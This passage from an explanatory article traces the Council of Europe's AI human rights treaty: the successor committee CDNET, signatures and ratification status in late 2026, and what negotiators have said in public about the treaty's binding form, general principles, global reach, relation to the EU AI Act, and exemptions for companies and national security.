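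The CAI's mandate ended in December 2025. The Committee of Ministers set up the Steering Committee for New and Emerging Digital Technologies (CDNET) to succeed the CAI from 1 January 2026. According to the Council of Europe's *New Committee Established*, CDNET is also the treaty's "custodian" until the treaty enters into force and the Conference of the Parties can take over. CDNET's first mandate runs to the end of 2027.

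CDNET first met in April 2026. It chose Hernández Ramos, the CAI's last chair, as chair and Schneider as vice-chair. The Council of Europe's *Draft Meeting Report* (2026) shows that much of the committee's agenda also came from the CAI. Members worked on additions to HUDERIA, including guidance on buying AI systems and on consulting the people they affect. They had not yet decided whether to cover technologies other than AI, such as quantum computing and neurotechnology.

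The committee admitted 34 organisations as observers, and Egypt and South Korea asked for observer status. But access still depends on governments. Türkiye objected to the International Network Against Cyber Hate, the Netherlands had the matter reopened, and the committee then postponed a decision.

### Legal status in December 2026

The treaty is not yet in force. According to Overheid.nl, 20 states and the EU had signed it by 23 October 2026, but only the EU had ratified it. On 2 December, the front page of the Council of Europe's Treaty Office showed no recent changes to this treaty.

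| Year of signature | Signatories |
|---|---|
| 2024 | Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Israel, Moldova, Montenegro, Norway, San Marino, United Kingdom, United States, European Union |
| 2025 | Bosnia and Herzegovina, Canada, Japan, Liechtenstein, Switzerland, Ukraine, Uruguay |
| 2026 | Albania, Armenia, North Macedonia |

Fifteen of the 20 states that have signed are members of the Council of Europe. The EU signed for its own 27 members, so only four of the Council of Europe's 46 member states are not covered by a signature: Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye. Of the 11 non-member states in the negotiation, Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay have signed.

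The EU ratified the treaty almost two years after signing it. The European Parliament consented on 11 March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). EU governments gave their approval on 21 April in the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026). The EU ratified the treaty on 15 May at a ministerial session in Chișinău, according to the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026).

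Entry into force requires five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe member states. The EU counts towards the five but not the three, because it is not a member state. Since its 27 members have not signed separately, the three will probably have to come from the 15 member states that have. In April, Moldova, which is one of the 15, told CDNET that it was trying to speed up ratification, as did Canada and Israel. The treaty takes effect only after a further three months, so it cannot enter into force before 2027.

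## What Bartholin has said in public about the negotiation

Bartholin has spoken at several public events on AI and data protection, but there is no known record of what he said about the negotiation. No recording, transcript, interview or article in his own words is known in English or Danish. Some may exist in French, the Council of Europe's other official language, or in the reports of other committees.

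Other participants have said more in public than Bartholin. Schneider, Juncher and several heads of delegation have explained why the treaty looks as it does. Their accounts cannot replace his, but they cover questions he would have faced too, and readers can check them against the drafts and meeting reports.

### His public appearances

Most of Bartholin's known appearances were at the Privacy Symposium, an annual data protection conference in Venice.

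| Date | Event | Subject | Bartholin's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | OECD digital ministerial meeting | No session listed | Speaker |
| 13 June 2024 | Privacy Symposium | International rules for AI | Listed speaker |
| 19 June 2024 | EuroDIG, a European forum on internet governance | How states negotiated the treaty | Apparently present, did not speak |
| 15 May 2025 | Privacy Symposium | Generative AI, law enforcement and national security | Announced panellist |
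| 2026 | Privacy Symposium | Convention 108+, the modernised data protection treaty | Moderator |

The session of 13 June 2024 came closest to the negotiation. His speaker profile lists it under the name of its conference track, "AI and Compliance". According to the Privacy Symposium's *International Regulatory Framework for AI* (2024), the organisers wanted the panel to discuss the benefits of multilateral agreements on AI, what a global framework should contain and when to expect progress. The treaty was four weeks old, so Bartholin presumably talked about it.

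The 2025 panel was instead meant to address government access to AI systems and data, and keeping data within national borders, according to the Privacy Symposium's *Generative AI, Law Enforcement and National Security* (2025). An advance notice, *Privacy Symposium Conference*, lists Bartholin with speakers from Europol, INTERPOL and OpenAI. By then he had moved to data protection, the subject of the session he moderated a year later, according to the Council of Europe's *Venice Privacy Symposium 2026* (2026).

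At EuroDIG, Bartholin's colleagues spoke rather than Bartholin himself. EuroDIG's *The Framework Convention on AI and human rights* (2024) names Louise Riondel, his co-secretary, among the organisers and Schneider as moderator. In the machine-made transcript, Digital Watch's *The Framework Convention on AI and human rights* (2024), David Fairchild, the head of the Canadian delegation, thanked a "Christian" whom he could see. Hernández Ramos, who then led the Spanish delegation, thanked "Christian, Badim and Luis", evidently Kristian Bartholin, Vadim Pak and Louise Riondel.

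The other two listed panellists, from Meta and the Swiss organisation Pour Demain, did not turn up, so everyone on the panel was a government representative who had helped make the treaty and had some interest in defending it.

### Why a secretary speaks with reserve

Fairchild represented Canada, so he could tell an audience what Canada had wanted. Bartholin represented no government, and he learned what governments wanted mostly in closed meetings. Governments had moved the drafting into a smaller group partly because their positions were leaking. If Bartholin had then said in public which delegations had blocked which proposals, they would have had a reason to keep things from him while he still had to prepare compromise texts for all of them.

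In June 2024 the treaty was also not yet open for signature. If Bartholin had presented a clause as an American victory or a European concession, he could have made it harder for some governments to sign.

Two officials' remarks in May 2025 show the difference between speaking for the organisation and speaking for oneself. Juncher told the Privacy Symposium that the treaty could create "an ideal framework for responsible AI", according to the Council of Europe's *Participation at the Venice Privacy Symposium 2025* (2025). That same week Jasper Finke, a German justice ministry official who had led his country's delegation, said at EuroDIG that the treaty was not perfect. He had first stressed that he was speaking in a personal capacity, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *The Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2025). Albina Ovcearenco, Bartholin's successor, organised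 the EuroDIG session, according to the Council of Europe.

### Why a binding treaty

Fairchild told EuroDIG in 2024 that diplomats in Geneva were hearing about killer robots and enormous benefits, but had no common rules for judging either. He said Canada wanted to take part because no other international agreement on AI was binding.

Brendan Dowling, Australia's ambassador for cyber affairs, said in December 2024 at the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), an annual UN meeting, that governments had trusted software and social media companies to protect people's rights and had "learnt the hard way" that this did not work. The transcript in Digital Watch's *The 1st international treaty on AI and Human Rights* (2024) attributes Dowling's words to Schneider, but Schneider had just introduced Dowling and thanked him afterwards.

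Both arguments fit CAHAI's 2020 conclusion that non-binding recommendations would not be enough. But Fairchild went too far in saying that a state takes on legal obligations when it signs a treaty, since those obligations depend on ratification.

Wolfgang Benedek of the University of Graz asked the EuroDIG panel what a binding treaty added to UNESCO's voluntary ethics code if a state could leave implementation to companies' self-regulation. Fairchild replied that half a loaf was better than none, which largely conceded the point about companies. For public authorities, the treaty does add something, because states must provide for risk assessment and complaints whatever method they choose.

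### Why general principles

Finke's main explanation was that specific rules take longer to negotiate than abstract principles, and the delegations were in a hurry. He also mentioned that the delegations came from different legal cultures and that the technology kept changing while they worked. He saw the principles as a starting point, which national legislators and the committee itself would make more specific.

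Hernández Ramos had given a more political explanation the year before, saying that Spain and some others wanted a specific bill of rights for AI. But many governments had no national law on AI and did not want an international one first, and some would have found it hard to win support for detailed rules at home. Only "very general principles" would keep these governments involved.

Fairchild compared the result to a rule that every state must have a cat that catches mice, whatever its colour or tail length. He also cited a British colleague who had observed that treaties usually raise the standard of existing national laws, but that in this case most countries had no such laws. Schneider made the same point at the IGF, saying that the negotiators had to set a baseline "from scratch".

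The drafts support the political explanation better than Finke's. CAHAI was considering a framework of general principles in 2020, before there was a text to negotiate. The zero draft's outright bans were gone by January 2023, more than a year before the negotiation ended. Lack of time does not explain their removal, though it may explain why nobody managed to restore such rules.

Delegations also seem to have settled on the form of the treaty fairly early. The word "framework" was still in brackets in January 2023, but it appears without them in the title of the Council of Europe's *Convention on AI and human rights (draft July 2023)* (2023), the working draft that followed the first reading.

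Delegations had less common ground on democracy and the rule of law. Fairchild said that they understood human rights well, but that things "fell off fairly quickly" when they asked what upholding democracy meant, and whether it meant protecting parliament or privacy regulators. They had little case law to guide them, so they went back to basic principles.

Schneider gave disinformation as an example. A binding rule might have required governments to decide what was true, and he thought it would be impossible in Switzerland for the state to tell the media what was right. Hernández Ramos replied that judges could apply general principles to particular cases, such as a deepfake. This is a reasonable defence of broad wording, but the treaty leaves the method to states, so the defence depends on states giving courts something to apply.

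### Why states outside Europe took part

Schneider has come closest to describing what Bartholin's office wanted. He told EuroDIG that there had been "hard fights" over whether to base the treaty on European instruments, chiefly the European Convention on Human Rights, or to make it attractive to other countries. Critics had accused him in the media of being too inviting to non-Europeans. But he said he "was convinced, and so was the Secretariat", that the treaty should aim for global reach, because most AI systems come from outside the EU and many from outside Europe.

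This is the chair's description of an office, so it does not show what Bartholin thought. It also leaves out the ministers, whose mandate had already given non-member states a place in the negotiation. Schneider and the secretariat therefore did not decide whether those states would take part, but they could influence how far the text accommodated them.

Later accounts have described that mandate as firmer than it was. A speech in the Council of Europe's *AI Policy Summit 2024* (2024) calls it an instruction to draft a legally binding treaty with global reach. The mandate's wording, reproduced in Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)*, was "an appropriate legal framework", which left the committee more choice.

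Schneider's remark is also relevant to the allegation that the secretariat, under American pressure, misrecorded the decision on closed drafting. A secretariat that wanted a global treaty had a reason to keep the United States involved. But Schneider openly said he wanted the same thing, and wanting it is not evidence that anyone misreported a meeting.

Fairchild thought it was the observers' job to keep the text usable for as many states as possible. He recalled at the IGF that participation grew during the talks, and the official list of participants confirms this. He wrongly named Colombia among the Latin American countries that joined, as it is not on the list.

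Türkiye and Australia took part but had not signed the treaty by October 2026. At the IGF, Işıl Selen Denemeç of Türkiye's Digital Transformation Office had described plans to align national rules with international commitments, and Dowling had praised the treaty's balance.

### How the treaty fits with the AI Act

The sharpest disagreement at EuroDIG in 2024 was over the EU's AI Act. Hernández Ramos said the Framework Convention would not exist without it. Fairchild said the convention did not need the Act, and that he had often argued this during the negotiation, to the European Commission's displeasure. He said "a European body of law is not interesting to Canada" when it signs an international treaty.

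Hernández Ramos had the order wrong if his words are taken literally, because the foreign ministers adopted the treaty four days before EU governments gave the AI Act their final approval. But the EU's institutions had reached a political agreement on the Act in December 2023, while the treaty's rules on companies were still undecided. EU governments therefore had less to lose from a looser treaty. That was the substance of Hernández Ramos's argument, and it is persuasive for the EU, though it does not show that Canada or Japan needed the Act.

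Hernández Ramos also claimed that the 27 EU states would have "no problems" with the private sector, because the Act would implement the treaty for them. Schneider objected that these countries were already struggling to apply several new EU digital laws at once.

Finke, whose government was bound by the EU's position, said only that negotiating the two texts in parallel created obstacles and that "we managed them all". Finke did not mention the delay in 2022 while the Commission waited for its mandate.

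### Companies and national security

Hernández Ramos acknowledged that the treaty was weak on companies. He said that outside the EU it relied on trusting countries such as Canada, the United States and Israel to regulate them, which is a fair description of Article 3, but he thought this was better than having no agreement.

Other speakers made the treaty sound stronger. Dowling said it showed that governments expected "all platforms" to preserve rights, although a state can decline to apply the detailed rules to platforms. Allison Peters of the US State Department welcomed a convention that "still allows companies to innovate", but did not mention in her opening statement that Washington had wanted to exclude most companies by default. She also called the treaty's priorities bipartisan, weeks before the change of administration.

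Stoyanova, a legal scholar at Lund University writing from outside the negotiation, argues in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* that the setting in which states negotiated the treaty affected how it covers public authorities and private companies. This argument fits Hernández Ramos's account better than it fits a purely legal explanation.

The negotiators spent more time on innovation than the text suggests. Fairchild recalled long discussions about how to protect research while still regulating AI during development. Mauricio Gibson, a British official, correctly told the IGF that the resulting exemption did not cover all research.

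Bartholin's own account would be especially useful on national security because he worked in counter-terrorism for years. The organisers of the 2025 panel in Venice asked how security agencies could use AI without compromising privacy and human rights. The AI treaty has a national security exemption, so an answer would have had to rely largely on other human rights and data protection law.

### How fast the committee worked

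Everyone who discussed the timetable remembered the negotiation as rushed. Hernández Ramos had doubted that the committee would finish, and Schneider joked that Fairchild kept reminding everyone how many hours were left. Finke said the committee had roughly a year and a half, from the zero draft of summer 2022 to the end of the talks in March 2024.

Those dates are nearly 21 months apart, but a year and a half is about right counting from September 2022, when delegations discussed the draft in plenary.

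The pace was also uneven. The committee completed its first reading of the revised draft by July 2023 and its second by December. That left less than three months for the third reading, when delegations still had to agree on the issues that divided them most, private companies and national security.

The committee had already missed its November 2023 deadline by then, so governments could perhaps have taken longer. Fairchild defended the decision to finish, telling EuroDIG that in some cases "getting a treaty is more important than getting the language right", and that later protocols could improve it.
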